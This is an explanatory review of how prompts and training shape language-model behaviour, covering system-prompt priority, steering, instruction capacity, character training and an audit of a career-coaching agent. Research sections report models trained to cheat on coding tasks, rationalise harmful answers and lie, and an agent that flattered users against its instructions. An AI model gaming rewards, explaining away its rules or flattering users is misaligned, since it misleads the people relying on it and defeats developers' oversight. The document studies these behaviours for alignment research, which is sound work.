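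Gemma-3-27B's chat format has no separate place for system text and adds it to the user's message, which may explain its score. Forceful wording worked only on some models. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised compliance by 0.27 on gpt-oss-20b but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Capital letters and "you must" may therefore do little on a model that hasn't learned to give system text more authority.

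### The choice inside the model

Llama-3.1-8B nearly always followed the user, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues checked whether its activations still showed which side it would follow. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

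The best probe predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. Some of this accuracy is expected, because certain rules win far more often than others. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which rule was in the system prompt scored 0.80, so the activations held information beyond these facts. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93.

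A probe's multipliers also define a direction among the activations, so the researchers used activation steering to test whether moving along that direction changed the model's choice. They trained one probe at layer 12 for each of four conflicts: JSON (a structured data format) or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They then averaged the four directions and added a multiple of the average to the activations as the model wrote.

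At the best steering strength, the share of unbroken replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%, but compliance hardly changed when the system prompt required JSON and the user wanted plain English. The direction that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts steered poorly. It raised compliance to only 16% and caused refusals and repetition.

Steering also distorted some answers. In one example, the user asked how to save money on a tight budget and wanted the answer in the past tense, but the system prompt required the present tense. Without steering, the model gave ordinary advice in the past tense. With steering, it wrote "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued in the future tense with similarly gloomy statements. The checking code counted this as a success because it checked mainly for past-tense verbs, so the reported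 compliance may be somewhat too high.

In another example, the steered model correctly began its reply with "Hello", but then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation of photosynthesis than before. One setting with a different direction looked twice as good as no steering, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops. The steering results also come from one small model and four conflicts about form, so they may not apply to rules about advice or safety.

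### How many rules a model can follow at once

A model may drop some of its instructions when there are many, even if none of them conflict. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. Each word counted as one instruction, and the list grew from 10 words to 500. Code checked the reports.

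When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer, included nearly every word on lists of up to about 150 words, then declined on longer ones. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell quickly to a low level. In most failures, the model left the word out completely rather than using a related form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With lists of around 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words near the end, but with much longer lists they missed words more evenly.

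These figures are now out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models, which scored 100% at 500 words. With a larger vocabulary, GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words at most list lengths up to 5,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half at 2,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems and published the test as a blog post. It also reran three older models and got results close to the original ones, which makes the comparison more credible.

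Instructions to include particular words are unusually easy to follow, because one required word rarely interferes with another, whereas a word limit competes with a demand for detail. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested GPT-4o on single writing rules before combining up to ten. Given one rule at a time, GPT-4o always added a title or avoided commas when told to, but it met a sentence count only 73% of the time and one type of character count 62% of the time.

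The average success rate over their 15 writing rules was about 90%. As an illustration, if a model had a 90% chance of following each of ten rules, independently of the others, it would follow all ten in only about 35% of replies (0.9¹⁰). So a model can follow most of its rules and still break at least one in most replies. Whether the rate for single rules or the rate for all rules together matters more depends on the product. A missing keyword may do little harm, but the tax-advice service needs its assistant to follow all four of its instructions.

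*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests that count a reply as correct only if it follows every instruction. In a study by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules, by 80 rules almost no reply from any of the five models was fully correct, regardless of the list's format or position. Results also depend on the checker. In a study by Harada and colleagues, a model acting as judge passed 66% of the replies with ten instructions, while code passed only 21%.

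Kutomanov's own experiment uses equally difficult rules. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so every replacement is either right or wrong. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still get 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. So how hard a prompt is to follow depends on how often its rules apply as well as how many there are.

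### Long answers and long conversations

Instructions also lose influence as text builds up after them. The theorems on attention in the previous section suggest one possible reason, which is that a fixed prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as the context grows. Kutomanov's review covers several tests of this decline, but many used models that are now old.

In SEQUOR, a 2026 test with 50-turn conversations, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and compliance with several rules at once fell by more than 38%. Replacing a rule halfway through brought compliance back to its initial level, but it then declined faster. A judge model scored the replies, so these figures are less certain than those from tests scored by code.

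MMMT-IF, a test from 2024, added formatting rules one at a time over as many as 20 turns. As the rules accumulated, the average share that three models followed dropped from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised this share by 22 percentage points on average. The models could evidently follow many of the rules they had missed, and part of the difficulty was finding those rules in the conversation.

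A hard task can have a similar effect in a single reply. Mittal (2026), also in Kutomanov's review, combined formatting rules with tasks such as a chain of arithmetic problems, and compliance fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for rules about the end of the answer and hardly at all for prohibitions. The rules could also make answers less accurate. One model's accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90% to 100%.

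### System prompt strength

Repetition and capital letters are crude ways to give a prompt more weight. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) describes a numerical control called system prompt strength. It is a form of contrastive decoding, a family of methods that choose tokens by comparing two sets of logits. Here both sets come from the same model under two different system prompts, whereas an earlier version compared a strong model with a weak one.

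For each token of the reply, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model with the target system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far, and record the logits, z_target.
2. Run it on the same message and reply with a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and record z_default.
3. Subtract z_default from z_target to get the change that the target prompt makes to each token's logit.
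4. Multiply this change by a chosen strength, α, and add it to z_target.
5. Turn the results into probabilities, pick a token, add it to the reply in both contexts and start again.

As a formula:

P(next token) = softmax(z_target + α(z_target − z_default))

Softmax is the usual conversion of logits into probabilities. When α is 0, the model behaves as it normally does under the target prompt.

Suppose a customer asks the tax-advice assistant whether a desk is deductible, and the reply can begin with only "Great", as in "Great question!", or "Yes". Under the default prompt, the logits for these words are 5 and 2. Under the service's prompt, which includes a rule against flattery, they are 4 and 3. The rule lowers the logit for "Great" by 1 and raises the logit for "Yes" by 1, but "Great" is still more likely. The figures in the table are invented.

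| Setting | Logit of "Great" | Logit of "Yes" | Probability of "Great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Target prompt, α = 0 | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Target prompt, α = 1 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Target prompt, α = 2 | 2 | 5 | 5% |

The method can only amplify a change that the prompt already makes. If the rule had left both logits at 5 and 2, no value of α would have helped.

Dong and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On IFEval, a standard test of countable rules, α = 1 raised strict accuracy for all five models by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. They report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the gains in their main table average about 3.1. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. The method also made results less dependent on phrasing. Across five wordings of the same rules, one model's accuracy ranged from about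 57% to 64% at α = 0 and from 65% to 69% at α = 1.

The largest gains came where the prompt went against the model's training as a capable, helpful assistant. Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of maths problems right when its prompt described a student who was bad at maths. At α = 2 it got 11% right, which is much closer to the role. But its accuracy when prompted to act as a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

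In another test, each model was given a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and asked a mix of suitable and unrelated questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of the unrelated questions at α = 0, 61% at α = 1 and 81% at α = 2. Dong and colleagues write that the models kept accepting suitable questions, but in their table this model's acceptance rate for those questions falls from 99% to 73% and then 44%, so much of the apparent improvement came from a general tendency to refuse.

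The formula amplifies every difference between the two prompts, including those the developer doesn't want. If "Captain" makes nautical phrases slightly more likely, a higher α makes them more likely still. A better second prompt reduces this problem. Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. With this contrast and α = 3, Llama-3.1-8B refused 63% of the unrelated questions and still accepted 96% of the suitable ones. The same change made Qwen-2.5-7B accept more suitable questions but refuse fewer unrelated ones. Developers can also use this kind of subtraction to remove an association, which a later section covers.

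The method takes about twice as much computation as normal generation, because the model runs under both prompts. It also requires access to the logits for the whole vocabulary, so Dong and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models. They suggest starting with α between 0.5 and 1, and going higher only if the model still fails to follow the prompt.

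## How prompting compares with training as a way to align a model

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) defines an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Companies usually train models to behave this way, but a prompt can produce some of the same behaviour. A good prompt often does about as well as training for single answers to ordinary questions. Training does better in longer conversations, or when a user tries to talk the model out of its role. A trained character isn't permanent either, because later training can weaken it.

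### An early alignment prompt

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic put the same text before every query to base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (individual weights). The text was 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it before any of the tests existed, so they could not have tailored it to the tests. Getting assistant-like answers from a base model in this way, with only instructions and examples, is called in-context alignment.

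For the main test, they wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse response, and checked which one each model favoured. A long response has a low probability simply because it contains many tokens, so they scored each response *a* to a query *q* by

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much the query raises the response's probability. The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models gained more. It even helped with harmful requests, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing one. The Bayesian account offers an explanation, which is that the conversations are evidence of a courteous, careful speaker, and such speakers seldom help with crimes in the training text.

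The prompt also reduced offensive language. Without it, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, and with it the trend reversed. The prompt made small models worse at programming but made the two largest better.

Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have significant limits. A prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training text, which is a problem for honesty. A model that imitates an honest-sounding assistant might falsely imply that it can book a flight, because the assistants it imitates could.

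### Context distillation

A 4,600-word prompt takes extra compute every time it is used. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting. Suppose the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will soon continue the sequence if someone begins counting.

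Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, in which training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's predictions without the prompt are from the original model's predictions with it. To compute it for a single token, multiply each candidate's probability under p₀ by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then add up the results.

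Suppose a reply can begin only with "Yes" or "Great". With the prompt, the original model gives "Yes" a probability of 80%. Without it, the model gives each word 50%. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If training raises the unprompted probability of "Yes" to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.03, and at 80% it is zero.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, including those for toxicity. Crowd workers who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit. However, the same workers hardly distinguished models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so they may have missed subtler differences. Distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning on the prompt shrank a lot when the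 researchers also gave both models a short prompt.

### Is alignment superficial?

Context distillation showed that training can absorb most of a prompt's effect. Researchers then asked how much of training's effect a prompt can reproduce. The 2023 paper LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and got a good assistant. Based on this result, the paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities when it learns to predict text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users.

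Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions one token at a time. They had the fine-tuned model write a reply, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7B, the two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the fine-tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

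These percentages make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller than it is. The base model was given the start of the fine-tuned model's reply, and almost any model will continue "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with a refusal. One changed token near the start can therefore determine the rest of the reply. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences in the earliest tokens.

URIAL is a prompt for base models that consists of a system prompt and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. Each answer restates the question in a friendly way, sets out its points in detail and ends with a short summary. One responds to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. It comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests a better alternative.

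GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models from 1 to 5 on 1,000 questions for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt beat fine-tuning and avoided some of its side effects. For example, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the fine-tuned version answered that it hadn't. Lin and colleagues took the results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They didn't recommend replacing fine-tuning everywhere, and thought it might still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

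### The reply in 2024

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
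| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on first answers only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the two models for which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. It lost clearly on first answers with the newer Llama models and GPT-4, and it lost every comparison on second answers. So the strength of the base model can't fully explain the earlier wins. The companies' fine-tuning had also improved, and URIAL had previously been compared with fairly weak versions of it.

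Part of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings, which are separate from the prompt. Lin and colleagues always picked the most likely token and penalized repeated ones. With these settings and no prompt examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned version did well under almost any settings, evidently because training had made good answers so likely that the method of picking tokens mattered little.

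Zhao and colleagues then altered the examples to find out what the model was using from them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with the three original examples and 6.83 with just their answers. With answers taken from unrelated kinds of question, it scored 3.73, compared with 6.25 with no examples. The base model was apparently copying the style of the answers, so examples in the wrong style lowered its score.

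First-answer scores levelled off after about 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Searching for especially helpful examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 7.81, still below the official fine-tuned version's 8.27. Second answers got worse with more examples, probably because every example ended after one reply. Rewriting the three URIAL examples as two-turn conversations raised the second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44, so some of the weakness came from the format of those examples rather than from prompting in general.

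The official fine-tuned models had learned from far more data than fits in a prompt, so for a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned base models on the same kind of examples they put in prompts. For the first answer in a conversation, Mistral-7B did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. A developer who has a few good examples and doesn't need long conversations may therefore gain nothing from training. For the second answer, fine-tuning worked better even though its examples also had only one turn, so the model had learned something more general than the format of the examples.

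*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) split the URIAL prompt into its examples, its system prompt and the formatting that marks who is speaking, and tested every combination on three sizes of Llama-2. The examples mattered most. The 7-billion-parameter model's worst score with examples (4.19 out of 5) was higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's best score without them (3.81).

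Zhao and colleagues found that the written rules made almost no difference on MT-Bench, but that benchmark hardly tests safety. Huang and colleagues did find an effect on safety. Adding the system prompt to a prompt that contained only examples raised the smallest model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 4.36 to 4.25. The addition didn't reduce the largest model's helpfulness.

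Huang and colleagues also tested factual knowledge with questions that people had typed into a search engine. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 42.2 without alignment, 34.3 with the URIAL prompt and 29.4 after Meta's fine-tuning, so prompting reduced its recall of facts less than fine-tuning did. But with a different prompt, which had done best in their earlier tests, the smallest model scored slightly below its fine-tuned version.

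These experiments support a limited form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. A base model already has much of the knowledge it needs to answer a single question, and a few examples in the prompt can get it to express that knowledge in a helpful style. The hypothesis explains much less well why fine-tuned models handle follow-up questions better and depend less on how the software picks tokens.

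### A constitution in the prompt or in the weights

Most developers now start from a model that is already an assistant and want to give it a particular character. They can describe the character in a constitution, a written statement of the values and traits they want the model to show. They can then put the constitution in the system prompt or use it to produce training data.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a training method of this kind and compared it with prompting. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. Each constitution has about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in two stages:

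1. A larger model read the constitution and answered questions in character, while the smaller model answered the same questions without it. Training made the smaller model favour the larger model's answers over its own.
2. The smaller model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts.

Like context distillation, the first stage moves the effect of a text into the weights, but a different model generates the prompted answers. The second stage adds details of the character that the constitution doesn't mention.

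*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses the loving constitution to compare prompting and training on one model. A group of models answers everyday questions, and members of the group judge pairs of answers against the constitution without knowing which models wrote them. Judgments count for more when they come from a model whose own answers rate highly, on the assumption that a loving model is better at recognising love. The ratings are centred on 1500, and a higher rating means closer agreement with the constitution.

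Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 with no constitution, the lowest of the six models in the group. It scored 1579 with the constitution in its prompt and 1573 after training on it. Under the rating formula, these gains correspond to multiplying the model's share of the group's approval by about 2.4 with the prompt and about 2.3 with training. Chang and colleagues give no margin of error, so it's best to treat the two as tied. The group was also small, with no model above 8 billion parameters, and the prompted and trained versions of Llama were both among the judges.

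Nobody in this comparison tried to make the model drop its character. If a developer's users have no reason to try, the result favours the prompt, which gave the same score without any training.

### When a user asks the model to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues tested what happens when a user tells the model to step out of character. They added this instruction, in eight wordings, to 500 ordinary requests. One version told the model to ignore any notion of role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A separate classifier, trained on replies from all 11 characters, then predicted which character had written each reply.

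Models with the constitution in the system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their character best on average. Activation steering worked much better than prompting on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

The first reason not to read this as a general weakness of prompts is that in this test a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, and these models had learned little about which to follow. A model that nearly always follows the system prompt when the two conflict, like the best one in the previous section's tests, might stay in a prompted character much better.

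The instruction also means something different to a prompted model than to a trained one. If a prompt tells an assistant to play a sarcastic character, answering in its normal voice is a reasonable way to obey a request for its "real identity". For a model trained to be sarcastic by default, the sarcastic voice is its normal voice, so it can obey the request and stay in character. The test shows that training changed the model's default behaviour, as Maiya and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show that a trained model would keep its character if a user explicitly asked for a serious answer.

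Another test checked whether the conversation itself could push the trained model out of character. The original, untrained model answered a question, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". F1 measured the classifier's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, counting both missed and mistaken identifications. After the first training stage alone, F1 was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Even a trained model can therefore fall out of character when the context contains a reply in another voice, and how the developer trains it makes a large difference.

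Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air judge which replies were more coherent. It chose the trained version over the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, whose prompted replies exaggerated the characters less. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the answers for the first training stage, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. These percentages probably need checking with human raters or another judge.

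They report that training had little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious character. Most scores did change little, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both benevolent characters they tested. A developer who trains a character into a model should therefore retest the model's other abilities.

### Whether a trained character survives later training

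A trained character that persists through a conversation can still disappear when the developer trains the model again. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scoring rewards bad behaviour, even by accident, the training works against the character.

They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution with five rules. The model had to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also had to prefer certain cheeses and favour America, two arbitrary preferences that made it easy to check what it had learned. The training combined invented documents about the rules, context distillation and reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded the model for following the constitution.

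Then they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, but only those rewritten as maths problems. The table gives the share of such requests, none of them used in training, that got a seriously harmful answer.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b without the character | 82% | about the same |
| With the character | 60% | nearly as high as without it |
| With the character, constitution still rewarded on some other prompts | – | 65% |

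Before this training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests. The character slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A model that had learned the constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay didn't come specifically from that rule.

The character did affect how the models reasoned. The character-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The character-trained models had kept some knowledge of their rules and learned to produce reasons not to apply them.

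Khursheed and colleagues tried to repair the damage with prompts. They put the constitution in the developer's message and, separately, started the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither method brought harmful answers close to their original level. Further training may change how a model responds to the same prompt.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. On one set of tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even when about a quarter of the training rewarded them for following the constitution in conversation. But on text tasks unlike the programming ones, they still cheated only about half as often as the original model. After learning to answer harmful requests, the original model lied more, while the character-trained models lied hardly more than before.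 The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even after further training that didn't reward the opposite.

These results come from one model, with one round of character training per constitution, and the researchers designed the rewards to cause misbehaviour. Training without such rewards may do less harm. Khursheed and colleagues cite Kutasov and colleagues (2026), who found that training on documents about a constitution kept its effect through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They also cite Baines and colleagues (2026), who found that a small share of conflicting examples could erase the effects of a similar method. How long a trained character lasts seems to depend on whether later training rewards the opposite behaviour, and a developer has to test whether the character remains after each round.

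### Prompting compared with activation steering

Activation steering often does worse than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (ICML 2026) attributes part of this gap to how differently the two methods act on each token.

Many steering methods add the same vector at every token. If hₜ stands for the activations at token t, v for a direction such as "concise" and c for a fixed strength, the steered activations are

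hₜ + c v

A prompt's effect varies from token to token. According to the implicit-update account, this is because the weight change that would reproduce a prompt is different for every token. For example, the rule "Do not flatter" matters most where a reply could begin with "Great question!" and very little in the middle of a calculation. A push that is the same at every token can be too weak at the start of the reply and disruptive during the calculation.

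The new method, called Prompt Steering Replacement, keeps a single direction but calculates the strength from the activations at each token:

hₜ + c(hₜ) v

The method learns its steering strengths by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. It imitates only cases where the prompt worked, so it could in principle do better than the prompt on average. It outperformed steering methods with a constant strength, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and in tests that gave the model a persona. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows countable rules. A single direction can't represent a complex instruction, such as one that sets both a word limit and a format.

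*Steer Like the LLM* covers only single instructions, not full system prompts. A method that works separately for each of the four instructions in the Captain Reed prompt may not work for all of them together. For now, steering is most promising for a single trait whose strength a developer wants to adjust. Even then, steering too strongly can ruin the text. In one example from Maiya and colleagues, a model steered towards sarcasm about vaccines wrote long strings of hyphenated capitals, while the trained version made an ordinary sarcastic remark.

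### Style, values, robustness and persistence

Prompting has worked best for changing a model's style. A few examples are enough to make a base model sound like an assistant, and a page of description can give an existing assistant a recognisable style. Training also works, but a developer who only wants a different tone has little reason to pay for it.

The evidence on values is more limited, because the tests measure how models behave in conversation, not what they do when following a value means giving something up. In these tests, prompts have a large effect. Chang and colleagues gave five leading models from 2025 the same five prompts, four of which described a persona. The prompt accounted for 79% of the differences in the models' ratings, and the underlying model for 21%. No persona prompt fully removed the effects of training, so the same constitution may produce somewhat different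 behaviour when a developer switches models.

Training can also make different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly let three models choose between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose them. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87.

The clearest advantage of training over prompting is that its effects are more robust, both in follow-up questions and against users who try to change the model's character. Most of the evidence comes from small models that give system prompts little priority, so the advantage may be smaller in models better trained to rank instructions.

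A character trained into a model carries over to new conversations without a prompt. If the developer retrains or replaces the model, though, a prompt is easier to restore because the developer can reuse the text. The new model may respond differently to the same text, so the developer has to repeat the tests with either method.

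## Where instructions fail against trained habits

A prompt can give a model a new character in a short test, but a deployed assistant has to follow a page of rules through long conversations. In 2025, one assistant that talked with young adults about their careers mostly kept to its limit on reply length, but it praised them in half of its replies even though its prompt told it not to be overly agreeable. It also almost never challenged them, although the prompt asked it to.

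### The career-reflection audit

Soh and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which participants worked through their career plans over four days. One group talked with the assistant, which was built on GPT-4o, and the other answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) later analysed all 17,930 turns of the conversations in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. The assistant wrote 9,317 of the turns, and 185 participants wrote the rest.

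The trial ran twice, first with students and then with a sample matched to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Between the two runs, the team rewrote the system prompt because the students found the agent repetitive. The model and the activities stayed the same, so the audit can show which behaviours changed along with the instructions.

Two people coded 100 of the agent's turns for moves such as praise, advice and challenge. Language models that agreed well with these coders then labelled every turn. The percentages in the table are shares of the agent's turns, except in the last row.

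| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% | Reply in one or two sentences | 72% |
| Advice | Offer suggestions or insights | 20% | Not mentioned | 8% |
| Several questions in one turn | Ask one question at a time | 39% | Ask open-ended, clarifying questions | 42% |
| Praise | Do not overdo positive feedback | 84% | Do not be overly agreeable or validate automatically | 52% |
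| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
| Sessions with at least 15 user responses | Required | 7% | No minimum | – |

The countable rule about length worked fairly well once it included a number. In the second run, 72% of replies fitted the two-sentence limit and 92% had at most three sentences. The agent also used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. The dispositional rules about praise and challenge worked much less well. Asking the agent to challenge participants made almost no difference, and 55% of participants in the second run finished the programme without being challenged.

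The figure for praise includes short openers such as "Great", which made up about 40% of the praise in the hand-coded sample. The agent therefore gave more substantial praise in roughly a third of its turns. The praise also depended little on what the participant had written. Its rate stayed between 48% and 57% whether participants were exploring options, describing a setback, changing a plan or typing fewer than ten words, but rose to 67% after they committed to something.

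The agent complied with the length limit less often as a session went on, from 82% of replies early on to 62% after the fifteenth turn. The task may also have contributed to the decline. The agent did worst in the third activity, where it had to collect three steps from the participant, with four details for each, and it often asked several questions in one reply.

Failures to follow countable rules are easy to detect, but some of these rules failed as well. The prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, but it asked several at once in 39% of its turns, and few sessions reached the required 15 responses. This minimum may have been especially hard to meet because the agent had to keep count throughout the conversation and the participant had to keep answering.

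### How strong the evidence is

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed none of the rules about manner. That conclusion is fair for the rules on challenge but too strong for those on praise, which fell from 84% to 52% of turns when the prompt's wording became firmer. The participants changed at the same time as the prompt, so the audit can't show how much of that drop came from the wording, or whether the two-sentence limit accounts for the whole improvement in reply length.

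The rule about praise, not to "automatically validate everything the user says", was also vague, since an agent that praises half of what people say arguably complies. The same prompt also called for a friendly tone that conveyed understanding and support. The steady rate of praise suggests that much of it was automatic, but a model following both instructions might also praise people often.

Challenge was the hardest behaviour to code. The coders counted a turn only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant hadn't already mentioned, so asking someone to say more about their own worry didn't count. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa is often low for rare behaviours because it corrects for chance, and two coders would often agree by chance that a rare behaviour is absent. The two coders gave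 the same answer for about 93 of the 100 turns (calculated from another agreement score in the study). A looser definition would probably give a higher rate of challenge, but the labelling model applied the same definition to both runs and found almost no difference between them.

The audit also doesn't prove that training caused the praise. Nepal and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who trace some of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear to the human preference judgments used in training. That makes a trained habit a likely explanation. A direct test would give the same prompt, with and without the rule, to versions of a model that had and hadn't been through this training.

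GPT-4o is now an old model, and the trial covered one topic in one country, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would praise or challenge people. But the trial shows that a rule can fail in most conversations without anyone noticing, because a reply that lacks a challenge looks normal.

### An instruction the agent did follow

In the trial, people who talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than people who filled in the survey. Flattery doesn't appear to explain this, because Nepal and colleagues found no link between the amount of praise a participant received and any outcome they measured.

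They did find a link with an instruction that the agent followed. The script for each activity told the agent to get the participant to settle on something, such as one goal or one obstacle. In the second run, the agent asked each participant for a decision about ten times on average. About 15% of the answers were not decisions, for example because the participant wanted to combine two options, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these participants then made a choice, but they worded it less firmly than people who had chosen in other circumstances.

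Participants who received more requests for a decision reported more doubt about their careers at the end. After adjusting for initial doubt, age and gender, one standard deviation more requests was associated with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt. This association, based on 107 people, was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Hesitant people also prompt more repeated requests, so their own indecision may explain part of the association.

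A developer who checked only whether the agent obeyed its prompt would have tried to fix the praise and left the requests for decisions alone. Developers have to measure separately whether the model follows a rule and whether the rule has the intended effect on users.

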